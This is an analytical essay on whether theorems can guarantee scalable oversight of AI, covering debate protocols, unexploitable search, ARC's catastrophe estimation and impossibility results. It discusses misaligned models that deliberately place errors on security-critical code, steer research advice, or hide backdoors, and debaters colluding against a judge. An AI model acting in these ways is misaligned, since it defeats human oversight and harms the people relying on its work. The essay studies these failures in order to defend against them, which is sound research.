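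A long mathematical proof is close to the worst case. One false step can ruin it, so a proof with 1,000 steps has a ρ of 1,000. Dividing it up differently doesn't help. If A keeps splitting the proof into halves, each split has a ρ of only 2, but reaching single steps takes ten rounds, and the ρ values multiply to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The protocol can accept such an argument if developers set the limit on ρ high enough, but then it saves nothing over checking every step.

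To get round this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean, which can check every step with little compute, and keep debate for claims that need human judgement. This would work well if only formal arguments depended on every step.

Many important arguments are informal but still depend on every step. A contract is acceptable only if each clause is, and a program is secure only if no part of it lets an attacker in. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that a prover defending a program supply many overlapping tests, so that the case doesn't depend on any one of them. This makes sense for ordinary bugs, which tend to show up in more than one test. It is less reassuring for a deliberately hidden flaw, because the program may pass every test and still be unsafe. The claim that an AI system's work contains nothing harmful requires ruling out such flaws,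 and it is one of the claims for which people most want scalable oversight.

Li and colleagues regard the restriction to stable arguments as natural. If each step relies on fallible human judgement, they say, one should be very suspicious of a conclusion that a single misjudgement could reverse. Chen, Kalai and Xi make much the same point. This is reasonable advice for a judge, but the restriction still leaves some questions out, and a fragile argument may be the only one available for a true and important answer.

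How often that happens is an empirical question that can't be settled by the theorems. Barnes thinks the honest debaters in her physics experiments might have done better by looking for more independent lines of evidence, so some of the arguments that failed there may have had stable alternatives. She also thinks it is easy to construct cases with no short, stable argument, though these may be rare in practice. Irving adds that a stable argument is useless unless the prover knows the answers to its parts. Without that requirement, a mathematician could encode almost any problem in a highly redundant form and produce as much "independent evidence" as they liked.

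Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case sketch, has suggested a test in which two debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem, and a judge who can't see it has to decide whether the proof uses a certain other theorem. Since a dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, the honest one has to argue about which proof a textbook author would find natural. Pfau chose this as a stand-in for research advice, where people rely on taste as much as on deduction, and he said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like there.

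## Whether a guarantee has to hold in the worst case

"Worst case" can refer to the hardest question anyone might ask, the best strategy an opponent might play, or the most dangerous model that training might produce. A theorem can cover only one of these.

The debate theorems hold against every strategy a dishonest debater could use. Most also hold for every question within their scope, although the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over questions. None holds for every model that training might produce, because the theorems compare strategies and don't analyze the training process. They also assume that at most one debater misbehaves at a time, so they would not apply if both debaters held back or cooperated against the judge.

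Debate theorems also leave a gap if developers use debate only in training and then let the model answer by itself. A theorem can show that a particular answer would lose a debate, but no debate takes place after training. Developers therefore need a claim about how often the model is right on new questions, which is the subject of learning theory.

### A hundred failures in a million

Guarantees in learning theory usually hold on all but a small fraction ε of cases. The standard theory treats the remaining failures as random draws from the data, which is why UK AISI worries about models that could choose which cases they fail on.

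Suppose a model reviews a million changes to a company's software, and 200 of them affect the code that decides who can log in. If ε is 0.0001, the guarantee allows 100 wrong answers. If those errors fall at random, the chance that any of them affects the login code is about 2%. If the model chooses where to fail, it can wrongly approve 100 of the 200 login changes and review everything else correctly.

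The two models have the same error rate, so an auditor who rechecks a random sample of answers can't tell them apart. Whichever model it is, an auditor who rechecks 10,000 answers has a 37% chance of finding no errors, and will otherwise most likely find one or two.

Developers could ask for a smaller ε, but ruling out every failure in a million answers would require an error rate well below one in a million. In the simplest learning problems, the number of training examples needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, so this would take more than a hundred times as much data.

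Concentrating training on the answers that matter is more efficient. If half of the training questions concern login code, an overall ε of 0.0001 limits the error rate on login code to 0.0002. Across 200 login changes, the model would then make at most 0.04 errors on average, however its errors are distributed. This works only if the login changes the model sees in use resemble those in training, and if developers know in advance which changes are dangerous.

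The argument shows that a low error rate is weak evidence of safety if training produces models that choose their failures. It leaves open whether training produces such models, and someone who thinks they are very unlikely can reasonably treat the 100 errors as ordinary mistakes.

### Taking the choice away from the model

A model may be able to do harm without giving wrong answers. Many tasks, such as writing code or giving research advice, have a large number of good solutions, and a misaligned model could always pick the ones that suit its own purposes. Its advice on which experiment to run next might be sound every time and still steer researchers away from something they have overlooked. The institute's paper *Unexploitable search* proposes making the model choose at random among solutions of similar quality, so that it can't coordinate its choices over many tasks.

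Rewarding randomness directly is one way to make a model's solutions random, but the model could earn the reward by varying its variable names while leaving the same security hole in every program. Theorists often force randomness by accepting only solutions that a random function maps to zero. That fails here too, because a long program may leave thousands of choices open, and no efficient method would find the solutions that pass.

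The proposal instead uses a game between two AI systems, Alice and Bob:

1. Bob secretly chooses a rule that labels some solutions "evil".
2. Alice, who can't see the rule, submits a solution.
3. If the rule does not label it evil, Alice wins.
4. If the rule does label it evil, Bob wins by producing a similar solution that scores about as well and is not evil under the rule. Otherwise Alice wins.

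Suppose a task has 16 equally good solutions. If Alice always submits the same one, Bob can learn to label it evil and win with any of the others. Alice can limit Bob to one win in 16 only by choosing each solution with equal probability. This works without anyone knowing Alice's hidden goal, because any predictable preference lets Bob win more often.

The proposal gets from randomness to safety by assuming that every bad solution has a good one nearby that scores about as well. Given this assumption and unlimited computing power, at least half of Alice's solutions are good at equilibrium. This helps against attacks that need many choices to go the attacker's way. An attack that needs 20 independent choices, each with an even chance of going its way, succeeds about once in a million attempts. But the guarantee is useless if a single bad solution is enough to cause a disaster, because the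 chance of a bad one can still be as high as 50%.

A commenter objected that the game could make a good model worse. If Bob's rules mostly detect real harm, Bob can reverse them and label the harmless solutions evil. Alice then has to submit harmful solutions about half the time to avoid losing. A defender of the proposal replied that few of Bob's possible rules would concern safety, and that a solution serving many harmful purposes at once would usually look bad. The defender also doubted that the game could keep out individual backdoors in code. The commenter preferred to penalise a model for departing from what a person would have done, but this requires a supply of capable people and may limit the model to human ability.

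The proposal is at an early stage. It leaves open whether the game still works when the players have limited computing power. It suggests an experiment in which researchers would train a model to write insecure code, then train it on the game and see whether the rate of security holes returns to normal.

### Hard problems that are usually easy

People who distrust worst-case analysis can point to several methods that work far better than their worst cases suggest. The best known is the simplex method, which George Dantzig devised in 1947 for problems such as finding the cheapest diet that meets nutritional requirements. The requirements define a many-sided solid in a space with one dimension per food, and the method moves along its edges from corner to corner, improving the result at each step.

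In practice the walk is usually short, but in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed a distorted cube on which Dantzig's version visits every corner. With 50 variables, that takes about 10¹⁵ steps, or 36 years at a million steps per second. People kept using the method because the problems they needed to solve were not like this one.

In 2001, Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained why the simplex method is usually fast in practice despite its slow worst cases. In their smoothed analysis, an adversary chooses the problem, and then a small random error changes every number in it. They proved that, whatever problem the adversary chooses, a version of the simplex method then takes polynomial time on average. The slow cases depend on exact coincidences between numbers, which real data rarely contain.

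SAT is the problem of deciding whether setting each variable to true or false can make a logical formula true. Theorists have known since 1971 that a fast method for every formula would mean P equals NP, which most of them think is false. Yet engineers routinely use SAT solvers to check computer chips, and modern solvers can often handle formulas with millions of variables.

These solvers still fail on some small formulas. One encodes the claim that 30 pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only 29 holes. It has 870 variables, and a standard solver can't refute it in a reasonable time unless its programmers have added code to recognise the pattern. Solvers also can't solve formulas that encode factoring RSA-2048.

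These examples are limited evidence about oversight, because chip designers don't try to make their formulas hard to solve, while a dishonest debater may look for arguments that are hard to check. Smoothed analysis also assumes that the input is randomly perturbed after an adversary chooses it. In a debate, the dishonest debater moves after the rules are fixed, and nothing random follows unless the protocol adds it, as Li and colleagues do when B picks which sub-claim to examine.

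### Hardness results and guarantees

A worst-case guarantee has the form "some method works on every input". A worst-case hardness result is the negation, "every method fails on some input". People draw different mistaken conclusions from the two.

A worst-case hardness result can overstate how hard a problem is in practice, because the inputs on which a method fails may never come up. Klee and Minty's result alone, for example, was not a good reason to give up on the simplex method. A worst-case guarantee can't overstate safety in this way, because it covers every input, including those that never come up. It can still mislead if its model leaves out something important, as when a model of a bridge omits resonance, and it may be impossible to obtain.

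The success of SAT solvers is therefore a good reason to doubt pessimistic forecasts based on hardness theorems, including some by supporters of theoretical work, such as Irving's hope that developers will use proofs of failure to decide which methods to abandon. It does not cast doubt on the conclusion of a debate theorem. A critic can use it only to argue that researchers who insist on such theorems may reject methods that would have worked.

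SAT solvers also suggest that being able to check answers in the worst case matters more than guaranteed speed. Nobody can promise that a solver will finish quickly, but when it finds a solution, anyone can check it by substituting the values into the formula. Many solvers also produce a proof when they report that there is no solution, and a simple program can check that proof. Engineers accept unreliable speed because they can check every answer.

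A debate protocol could make the same tradeoff by guaranteeing soundness in the worst case, so that no liar could win reliably, and completeness only for the kinds of argument that usually come up. Prover-estimator debate already works roughly like this, since only completeness depends on the honest prover having a stable argument. I think this is the most defensible version of the worst-case standard. Its practical weakness is that developers will be tempted to use something less safe if the protocol rejects too many true answers.

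### Estimating catastrophe instead of excluding it

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, hope to prove a different kind of theorem that would let them calculate, from a network's internal structure, how often it will do something catastrophic.

Testing can't answer this when catastrophes are rare. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, they all hold with probability 10⁻¹⁸, so it would take about 10¹⁸ tests to see this once. Someone who knows the three conditions can estimate each probability separately, with about three million tests in all.

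This calculation assumes that the conditions are independent. Mathematicians often reason this way when they lack a proof. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano and colleagues tried to give exact rules for such reasoning, which they call heuristic argument. A heuristic argument gives an estimate that someone can later overturn by pointing out a connection between the parts, whereas nothing can overturn a valid proof. They left open the problem of finding an estimator with all the properties they wanted.

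A heuristic argument about a network can succeed only if there is some reason for the network's behaviour. ARC bases its hope that such reasons exist on a principle proposed by the mathematician Timothy Gowers: an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. In *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC turns this into a conjecture about circuits. Scott Aaronson describes a version for neural networks in *Theory and AI Alignment*.

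Suppose a network reads 20 bits and outputs ten numbers, and call an input bad if all ten are negative. There are 1,048,576 possible inputs. If the network's weights are random and each number is equally likely to be positive or negative, each input has a one in 1,024 chance of being bad, so we should expect about 1,024 bad inputs. If the inputs behaved independently, the chance of having no bad inputs would be about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. A network with no bad inputs must therefore be special in some way.

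The conjecture says that every network with no bad inputs is special in some way that a short piece of advice can identify. More exactly, it says there is a fast checking program that accepts every such network when given the right advice, but rejects 99% of random networks whatever advice it is given. If the figure were 100%, the circuit version of the conjecture would imply that NP equals coNP, meaning that every "no" answer to an NP problem also has a short proof. ARC, like most theorists, thinks that NP does not equal coNP. The 99% figure allows the program to accept a few networks that do have bad inputs.

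Aaronson is sceptical of the conjecture. He suspects that when a network has no bad inputs, the reason may by default be too scrambled to state briefly. He likes the conjecture anyway, because we would learn something from either answer about how far people can understand networks from their weights. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), John Dunbar and Aaronson worked out when the question makes sense for very wide random networks. With some choices of the function each neuron computes, a random network gives nearly the same output for every input, so having no bad inputs would not be surprising. They are "agnostic" on whether the conjecture is true. ARC has said it might change direction if the conjecture turned out to be false.

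Even if the conjecture is true, the checking program only has to reject most random networks. Training doesn't produce random networks, and a misaligned network might behave badly on some inputs and also have structure that makes the program accept it. The conjecture is therefore a weaker basis for safety than the soundness of a debate theorem, which holds against every dishonest debater.

Unlike the debate theorems, ARC's wider programme tries to cover every model that training might produce. Its "matching sampling principle" is that for any setting of a network's weights, there is a short explanation that lets an estimator do at least as well as random testing in a similar amount of time. The estimator only has to be accurate on average over randomly chosen questions about the network. The principle is therefore worst-case over models but average-case over questions, roughly the reverse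 of what Li and colleagues proved about debate.

Someone would still have to find the explanation. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that no fast algorithm can learn anything from its code beyond what it does on each input. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, studying the finished network would be a hopeless way to find the explanation. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes to watch the network during training and record each new structure as it forms. If recording takes as long as training, the whole process takes twice as long as training alone.

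So far, ARC has shown that it can beat random testing on wide networks whose weights are still random, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). The method follows an approximate probability distribution through the network, layer by layer, without running the network on any input. Trained networks are harder because training adds structure. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. ARC's executive director calls the agenda "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

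### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Two papers argue that general guarantees of alignment are unattainable. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) treats alignment as a conversation in which people and AI systems exchange messages until they agree. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) considers a verifier that examines a whole AI system and classifies it as aligned or not.

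| Result | What it assumes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Nayebi's general bound | N cooperative, perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power must agree, to within ε, on the expected value of each of M objectives | For some objectives and starting beliefs, they must exchange at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits |
| Nayebi's sampling bound | Agents with limited computing power learn about one another's beliefs by drawing samples | For some rare events, the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of possible states |
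| Agarwal's first theorem | The verifier must be right about every network on every input, and P does not equal NP | The verifier can't always finish in polynomial time. If the networks can simulate any computer program, no verifier can do the job at all |
| Agarwal's second theorem | For any finite set of test inputs, some aligned system and some misaligned one behave identically on all of them | A fast verifier that never approves a misaligned system must reject some aligned ones |

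Nayebi's general bound matters mainly when there are very many objectives or agents. If the constant it leaves out were 1, two agents with ten objectives and an ε of 1% would need about 270 bits, less than a short text message. With a billion objectives, they would need about three gigabytes. Nayebi reasonably concludes that developers should agree on a small set of values instead of trying to encode every value.

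A debate about a single answer has one objective and three participants. The judge has to reach the right verdict but doesn't have to end up sharing the debaters' beliefs. The general bound is therefore far from ruling out debate. Nayebi classes debate as a single-objective framework that depends on a correct and unbiased judge.

The sampling bound applies to a search for a rare case. In debate, the judge doesn't have to search for that case if a debater can point to it, as B does in the fire station example but can't do against an obfuscated argument. The bound is more relevant to a judge model that learns from examples, since it may never see the rare cases that matter.

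Nayebi infers that "reward hacking is globally inevitable" in large state spaces. This claim goes further than the proof supports, since the proof constructs one task on which sampling fails. Like Klee and Minty's cube, the construction doesn't show how often such tasks arise. Nayebi's practical advice is still sound, which is to concentrate on the parts of the state space that matter most for safety and search them using adversaries and interactive protocols.

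Agarwal's first theorem rests on established results about verifying networks and programs. It is a worst-case hardness result, like the one for SAT, so developers can't use it to determine how hard their own network would be to verify. Agarwal also notes that the undecidable case does not apply to deployed language models, which have limited memory and precision.

The second theorem has a more serious problem, which is that its proof assumes a fast verifier learns about a system only by trying inputs, even though Agarwal defines the verifier as having the system itself. In the paper's main example, a system takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 whenever that number is above some threshold θ. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A verifier that tries finitely many inputs may miss the difference between thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06, but one that can read θ doesn't need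 to try any. So the theorem is right about testing from the outside, but it doesn't rule out methods that read the weights, such as those ARC is looking for.

Neither of Agarwal's theorems applies to a protocol that checks one answer at a time. People could verify the factors of RSA-260 without deciding whether Eric Lu was trustworthy in general, and a debate also ends with a verdict on one claim. The theorems are relevant to a plan to train a model by debate and then let it answer alone, because that plan needs a claim about the whole model. Agarwal's framework still allows the statistical claim that the model is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions like those tested. A developer worried about where those errors fall could keep running debates after training, at least on the answers that could do the most damage.

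## Whether asymptotic bounds say anything about finite systems

A developer can accept that a protocol works against every dishonest debater and still not know whether it is practical to run. Most debate theorems give asymptotic bounds on the resources a protocol uses, and critics object that these bounds leave out the numbers a developer needs.

### What the notation leaves out

An O(n²) bound doesn't specify the constant factor or the problem size above which the bound holds. A company with a budget needs to know the cost for questions of a particular size, which it can't calculate from a growth rate alone.

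Even without hidden constants, a polynomial-time procedure can be impractically slow. Suppose one procedure takes n¹⁰ steps and another takes 2^(n/10), where n is the size of the problem. Theorists would call only the polynomial one efficient, but on a problem of size 100 it takes 10²⁰ steps, while the exponential one takes 1,024. The polynomial procedure becomes faster only once n is close to 1,000.

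Complexity classes are an equally loose guide to what human judges can do, because they describe how difficulty grows with the size of a problem, and a judge has a fixed number of hours. A person can work out by hand whether a logical formula with fewer than ten short clauses can be true, although the general problem is as hard as any in NP, but can't multiply a trillion numbers, although multiplication is in P.

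A problem can also be in P without anyone knowing a fast way to solve it. For example, some short program prints a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, because the proof could be written into it. The existence of that program didn't help mathematicians before Andrew Wiles found a proof in the 1990s.

### The cost of one protocol

Li and colleagues' protocol is a good test of the objection. With d rounds of splitting into q parts, an exhaustive check takes q^d human judgements. If each split has a sensitivity of ρ, the protocol takes on the order of ρ^d log n judgements. The table shows the main terms for claims about the majority of 99 papers.

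| Rounds of splitting | ρ^d if A claims 66 supporting papers (ρ = 4) | ρ^d if A claims 50 (ρ = 50) | Exhaustive check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,024 | 310 million | 9.5 billion |
| 7 | 16,384 | 780 billion | 9.3 × 10¹³ |
| 10 | 1.05 million | 9.8 × 10¹⁶ | 9.0 × 10¹⁹ |

The table leaves out the logarithmic factor, which comes from repeating the debate until a lie is very unlikely to survive. Each run catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d, so about 4.6 × ρ^d runs are enough to catch it 99% of the time. With ρ at 4 and five rounds, that is about 4,700 runs, or two working weeks for a judge who spends a minute on each final question. Ten rounds would take 40 working years. With ρ at 50, even five rounds would take 12,000 years, compared with 79,000 for checking everything.

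The table also leaves out how long each step takes. An honest A has to answer all 99 sub-claims in every round, or as many as 2.3 million answers over 4,700 five-round debates. A model could manage this if each answer took a second of computing. But Li and colleagues call the time per answer T, and their theorem puts no limit on it, so T could be months if settling a sub-claim required a laboratory experiment.

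Another hidden constant has a larger effect. Li and colleagues say that the number of rounds, d, is normally O(log n), and any constant in front of the logarithm ends up in the exponent of the bound. With ρ at 4, the main term is n² if d is log₂ n, but n⁴ if d is twice that. For n = 32, those are 1,024 and about a million. With ρ at 50 and d at log₂ n, the main term is about n^5.6, compared with about n^6.6 for exhaustive search, which is also polynomial.

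We can still draw some conclusions from these figures. Nobody could check every branch of a ten-round argument, since even a computer making a billion judgements a second would need about 2,900 years. With five rounds and a ρ of 4, a hidden constant would have to be about nine million to cancel the protocol's advantage over exhaustive search, but with a ρ of 50, a constant of 30 would be enough.

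For this protocol, the objection applies much more to the big-O summary of the theorem than to the theorem itself. Developers don't have to guess the constant, because the proof gives an explicit probability for each run. The matching lower bound applies to each argument, not just to very large ones. At 99% reliability, the upper and lower bounds on the number of human judgements differ by a factor of less than five.

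Other results are harder to turn into numbers. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen and colleagues give a protocol with one untrusted model, in which the checker puts roughly σd/ε questions to the oracle. σ sets the required level of certainty, d counts the levels of questions that depend on earlier answers, and ε is the tolerated fraction of wrong answers. If σ is 20, d is 5 and ε is 1%, this comes to 10,000 questions. The protocol then saves nothing on a task that needs 10,000 judgements. On a task that needs ten million, it appears to save a factor of 1,000, but the notation hides powers of logarithms, which could remove much of the saving. A developer would have to work through the proof to find out how much.

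### From theorems to working software

Theorists have faced this objection before. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. In a probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP, the prover encodes a proof so that errors show up almost everywhere, and the verifier reads only a few random places. Theorists showed in the 1990s that reading three bits of a suitably encoded proof can be enough.

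Theorists had hoped that an ordinary computer could use probabilistically checkable proofs to check the work of unreliable supercomputers. Walfish and Blumberg report in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them* that a direct implementation of the original theory would have needed thousands of years to produce and check a proof, and more bits of storage than there are atoms in the universe.

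From about 2007, theorists found protocols that required much less work from the prover, and engineers began to build systems from them. Reports of trillionfold speedups over the unrefined protocols became common. By 2015, Walfish and Blumberg could compare working systems on the same hardware, using tasks such as multiplying two 128×128 matrices.

Multiplying two 128-row matrices directly took 3.5 milliseconds with ordinary arithmetic and 103 milliseconds with exact arithmetic. Checking someone else's answer with a system called Pinocchio took 10 milliseconds, not counting setup. For matrices with m rows, the checking work grows as m² and the multiplication as m³, but checking has a larger constant factor, so it was still slower than ordinary multiplication at this size. If both growth rates held exactly, the two would take the same time at about 370 rows.

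Setup could take much longer. In a system called Ginger, the verifier needed about a day to prepare, and recovered that time only after 980,000 exact multiplications. The prover usually had to do several orders of magnitude more work than the computation itself required. Walfish and Blumberg called the systems "basically toys", but thought engineers might close the remaining gap within a few years.

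Their optimism was justified. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2026 that SNARKs, which are short proofs that a computation was done correctly, are already widely used. Critics in the 1990s would have been wrong to infer that nobody would ever run what the theorems described, even though nobody could at the time. But the work took two decades and a lot of engineering, and Irving expects superintelligence within two to three years. He told 80,000 Hours that AI systems may speed up theory more than experiments, because a computer can check and reward proofs automatically.

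The comparison with oversight is also weaker because a software verifier has to know exactly which program the prover was supposed to run, and human judgement can enter that program only as an oracle. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no single-prover system works for every computation that uses an oracle. If the result depends on every one of the oracle's answers, the verifier has to check them all.

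The engineers were also making computation faster, which is much easier than reducing the attention a person has to give. Faster processors don't help a judge read a disputed paragraph. They help only to the extent that models can accurately predict the judge's decisions instead.

### Explicit bounds in cryptography

Cryptographers dealt with hidden constants more directly. Many of their early proofs showed that an attacker limited to polynomial time has a negligible chance of success once the key is long enough. Someone choosing a 2,048-bit key can't rely on this, because "long enough" might mean a million bits. In the 1990s Mihir Bellare, Phillip Rogaway and others began to prove statements about attackers with a given number of steps and a given chance of success, an approach they called concrete security.

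Digital signatures show how a factor that makes no difference to an asymptotic bound can matter in a finite system. In one scheme based on RSA, the signer first computes a hash, a fixed-length fingerprint of the message. The original proof shows that anyone who can forge a signature with probability p after computing q hashes can also break RSA with probability about p/q. The factor of q is polynomial, so it doesn't change the asymptotic theorem. But an attacker might compute 2⁶⁰ hashes, and the proof then rules out forgery only if RSA is about 2⁶⁰ times as hard to break as the signatures need to be.

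The US standards agency estimates that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key takes about 2¹¹² steps. The original proof guarantees that level of security only if the signer's key is longer than 3,072 bits. In 1996 Bellare and Rogaway published another scheme, whose proof loses almost no security, so a 2,048-bit key is enough. The two schemes had looked equally good asymptotically, but explicit numbers gave users a reason to prefer the 1996 scheme. However, nobody has found an attack that exploits the gap in the older proof, and later proofs have narrowed it.

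In the debate protocol of Li and colleagues, with ρ at 4 and five rounds, a liar may lose as few as one run in 1,024. If the judge makes random mistakes on 1% of final questions, then in 4,700 runs an honest A loses about 47 and a liar about 52. Those totals are too close to tell the two apart reliably. Doing so with 99% confidence in both directions would take about 245,000 runs, roughly 50 times as many as with a perfect judge, because the evidence against the liar in each run is much smaller than the judge's error rate.

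Debate and cryptography both have an adversary, and designers of both have to choose definite numbers in advance. Cryptographers can base theirs on decades of research on factoring, including factorisations such as that of RSA-250, which show how much effort the best known attacks need. For debate, someone would have to measure ρ, the number of rounds and the judge's error rate on the arguments that developers care about, and these may vary between subjects. An error rate measured on ordinary questions may also underestimate how often the judge errs on the questions a dishonest debater steers them towards.

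### Complexity classes as analogies

Theorems about unlimited debaters are even further from finite systems. After the 2018 proof that debate reaches PSPACE, some researchers ranked other oversight proposals the same way. They assumed a judge who can solve any problem in P and a perfectly trained model with unlimited computing power, then looked for the hardest class of problems on which the judge could trust the model's answers.

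Training a model to imitate a person reaches only P, because the model is no better than the person. Debate with cross-examination reaches NEXP. In amplification, a person answers questions with the help of a model, which is trained to imitate the person working with that help. Some versions of amplification reach every problem that a computer can decide given unlimited time.

A critic can use these results to argue against the proposals. A perfectly trained debater would solve large instances of the hardest problems in PSPACE, but no physical machine can do that if those problems are as hard as theorists think. So nobody can build a perfectly trained debater, and if the argument for the safety of debate covers only perfectly trained debaters, it doesn't apply to any system that people could build.

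A defender of the rankings can accept this and treat the proofs as analogies that help researchers see how far a proposal could extend a person's judgement in principle. On this view, real models need separate guarantees that hold when play is not optimal. Another defence compares the proofs to convergence proofs in reinforcement learning, which show that an algorithm would eventually learn the best strategy under ideal conditions. Practitioners then adapt the algorithm to real conditions, but may trust it more because the original works in principle.

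Some of these analogies are better than others. The debate proof works by narrowing a large dispute to one small step, which is also why people expect debate to help a human judge. The proofs for several other proposals have the model simulate a computer, working out the contents of one memory cell at a time, and nobody expects people to oversee AI systems that way.

The rankings are also a poor way to choose between proposals, because they reflect only what people have proved so far. One form of amplification was first ranked at PSPACE. Someone then found a better proof for the same method, which raised its ranking to EXP, the class of problems a computer can solve in exponential time.

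Later debate theorems answer part of the critic's argument by limiting the honest debaters' computation, but they don't show that training would produce good strategies.

### Choosing between two algorithms

Irving's argument to 80,000 Hours requires less from a theorem. AI companies can choose from a huge number of training methods. He hopes Resolution can show, in a simple model, that one algorithm overcomes a certain obstacle and another doesn't, and then advise companies to try the one that works. The companies would still have to tune and test it on their own systems, much of which outsiders can't see. He says nobody can currently prove that any oversight method in use would work even in a simple model of an AI system with superhuman heuristics.

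A theorem used as a filter only has to rank two algorithms correctly at the problem sizes developers care about. It doesn't have to predict the resources either one uses. Asymptotic bounds can still get the ranking wrong. For problem sizes below about 1,000, n¹⁰ is larger than 2^(n/10), even though it grows more slowly. The difference between two growth rates must therefore be large enough to outweigh whatever the notation hides, and the trillionfold speedups in verifiable computing show that it can hide very large factors. A developer can trust the comparison between a ρ of 4 and exhaustive search because the proof gives the constants, not just because a factor of nine million is large.

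A filter can also reject methods that work, as theorists might have done with the simplex method. A closer example is Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that estimates how much reward each action will lead to. It has a convergence proof for problems small enough to list every situation in a table. The proof does not cover Q-learning with neural networks, and by the mid-1990s researchers had found simple cases in which related approximate methods never converge. DeepMind nevertheless made two changes that kept training stable and used Q-learning with a neural network to learn dozens of Atari games. The theory would have been useful for choosing where to start experimenting, but anyone who used it to discard methods would have missed this result.

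To show that theorems are a good filter for oversight methods, theorists would need to make predictions that experiments could disprove. They could pick two methods that do equally well on current models and predict, before anyone runs the larger experiment, which will fail as tasks grow and roughly when. For example, experimenters could plant false sub-claims that neither debater can locate, then add rounds. If a protocol relies on the honest debater to find the flaw, it should soon do little better than guessing. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, with ρ at 4, random picks should still catch at least 25% of lies after one round, 6% after two and 1.6% after three.

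One success of this kind would not be enough. A fair record would also include methods that theory rejected but that later worked, and failures that ordinary experiments would have found just as soon, such as obfuscated arguments, which people found by holding debates. The most persuasive case would be a method that a company dropped because of a theorem and that later failed on a larger model, as the theorem predicted.

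## Whether training and human judges meet the theorems' assumptions

Critics most often attack the assumptions that the trained debaters play the protocol well and that the judge answers the final questions correctly. If either assumption fails, the protocol is of little use, even if its constants are known and small enough to be practical.

### Finding the honest strategy

The debate theorems don't show how training would find the honest strategy. Similarly, theorists have long known that in chess either one side can force a win or both can force a draw, but knowing this doesn't help anyone learn to play. *Learning Theory*, another page of UK AISI's research agenda, includes the problem of finding a learning rate that would guarantee that debate training converges to honest play. The institute says it knows of no earlier work on this problem.

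*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) treats debate as a problem of learning from an unknown judge. In each round a question arrives, the Proposer answers yes or no, and the Proposer and Responder take turns giving arguments. The judge then says which answer the arguments support. The debaters know a set of possible judges but not which one they have. The correct answer is the one that a Proposer who knew the judge could defend against every reply, but nobody ever tells the debaters what it is.

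In one example, the same question comes up in every round, and the Proposer has two possible arguments. The first makes the judge announce the correct answer whatever the Responder says, while the second makes the judge accept the Responder's answer. If the Responder always agrees with the Proposer, a Proposer that starts with the wrong answer and the second argument wins every round and has no reason to change. The chance of starting this way is one in four, so over 1,000 rounds the pair makes at least 250 mistakes on average.

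This agreeable Responder is optimal if theorists score it by its worst-case losses, because a perfect Proposer would beat any Responder every time. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose counting only the losses that the Responder could have avoided. Under that measure, the Responder should always disagree, and the average falls to at most 1.5 mistakes. Ordinary training would probably push the Responder the same way, since it rewards actual wins, and in this example disagreeing never turns a win into a loss. The example is therefore mostly relevant to which objective theorists should analyse.

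Another example compares competing debaters with cooperating ones. The judge announces the answer to one special question whatever anyone argues. The answer to every other question is no, but the argument that proves it varies, so the Proposer has to guess which one to use. Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, while competing debaters can be wrong half the time even if both have the best possible worst-case score.

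Lechner and colleagues conclude that learning can be impossible for competing debaters, but their example supports a weaker claim. Their Proposer guesses at random whenever the special question comes up, even after the judge has announced the answer. Guessing counts as optimal only because the Proposer could do equally badly on the other questions. A competing Proposer that remembered the announcement would have the same worst-case score and make at most one mistake.

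They suggest that developers look into training debaters to cooperate. But the cooperating debaters in their model share the goal of making few mistakes, and a developer can't reward that directly when nobody sees the mistakes. The obvious substitute is to reward both debaters for the judge's approval, but the debaters could then work together to mislead the judge.

### How a few wrong verdicts multiply

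Lechner and colleagues' main result about errors concerns cooperating debaters. They define d as the most mistakes that the best deterministic debaters can be forced to make with a perfect judge, and show that k wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to d × k.

The proof uses a single question, asked repeatedly. When d is 10, there are 40 possible arguments. If the answer is yes, exactly one of them convinces the judge, and if it is no, none does. The debaters can try two arguments per round, so with a perfect judge they would find the answer within 20 rounds. If yes and no are equally likely and the debaters say no until an argument works, they make about five mistakes on average.

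If the judge wrongly rejects the convincing argument the first 20 times it appears, the debaters have to try each argument 21 times to be sure, which can take 420 rounds. They make about 110 mistakes on average, and no other strategy does better. The proof gives a higher figure, almost 200 mistakes in 800 rounds, because it assumes yes and no remain equally likely even after many arguments have failed. Correcting this roughly halves the figure, but the number of mistakes still grows in proportion to d × k.

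In ordinary online learning, someone tells the learner the answer after each round. If k of those answers are wrong, a good learner makes about k mistakes plus a number that grows more slowly than k. The debaters do worse because they see only verdicts on particular arguments, and one wrong verdict can keep them from seeing the only argument they could have learned from.

The debaters can also keep the average number of mistakes at or below 16 × d × k by running 4k copies of their learning procedure, answering by majority vote, and showing each verdict to one copy chosen at random. Most copies then never see a wrong verdict before the debaters have learned the answer.

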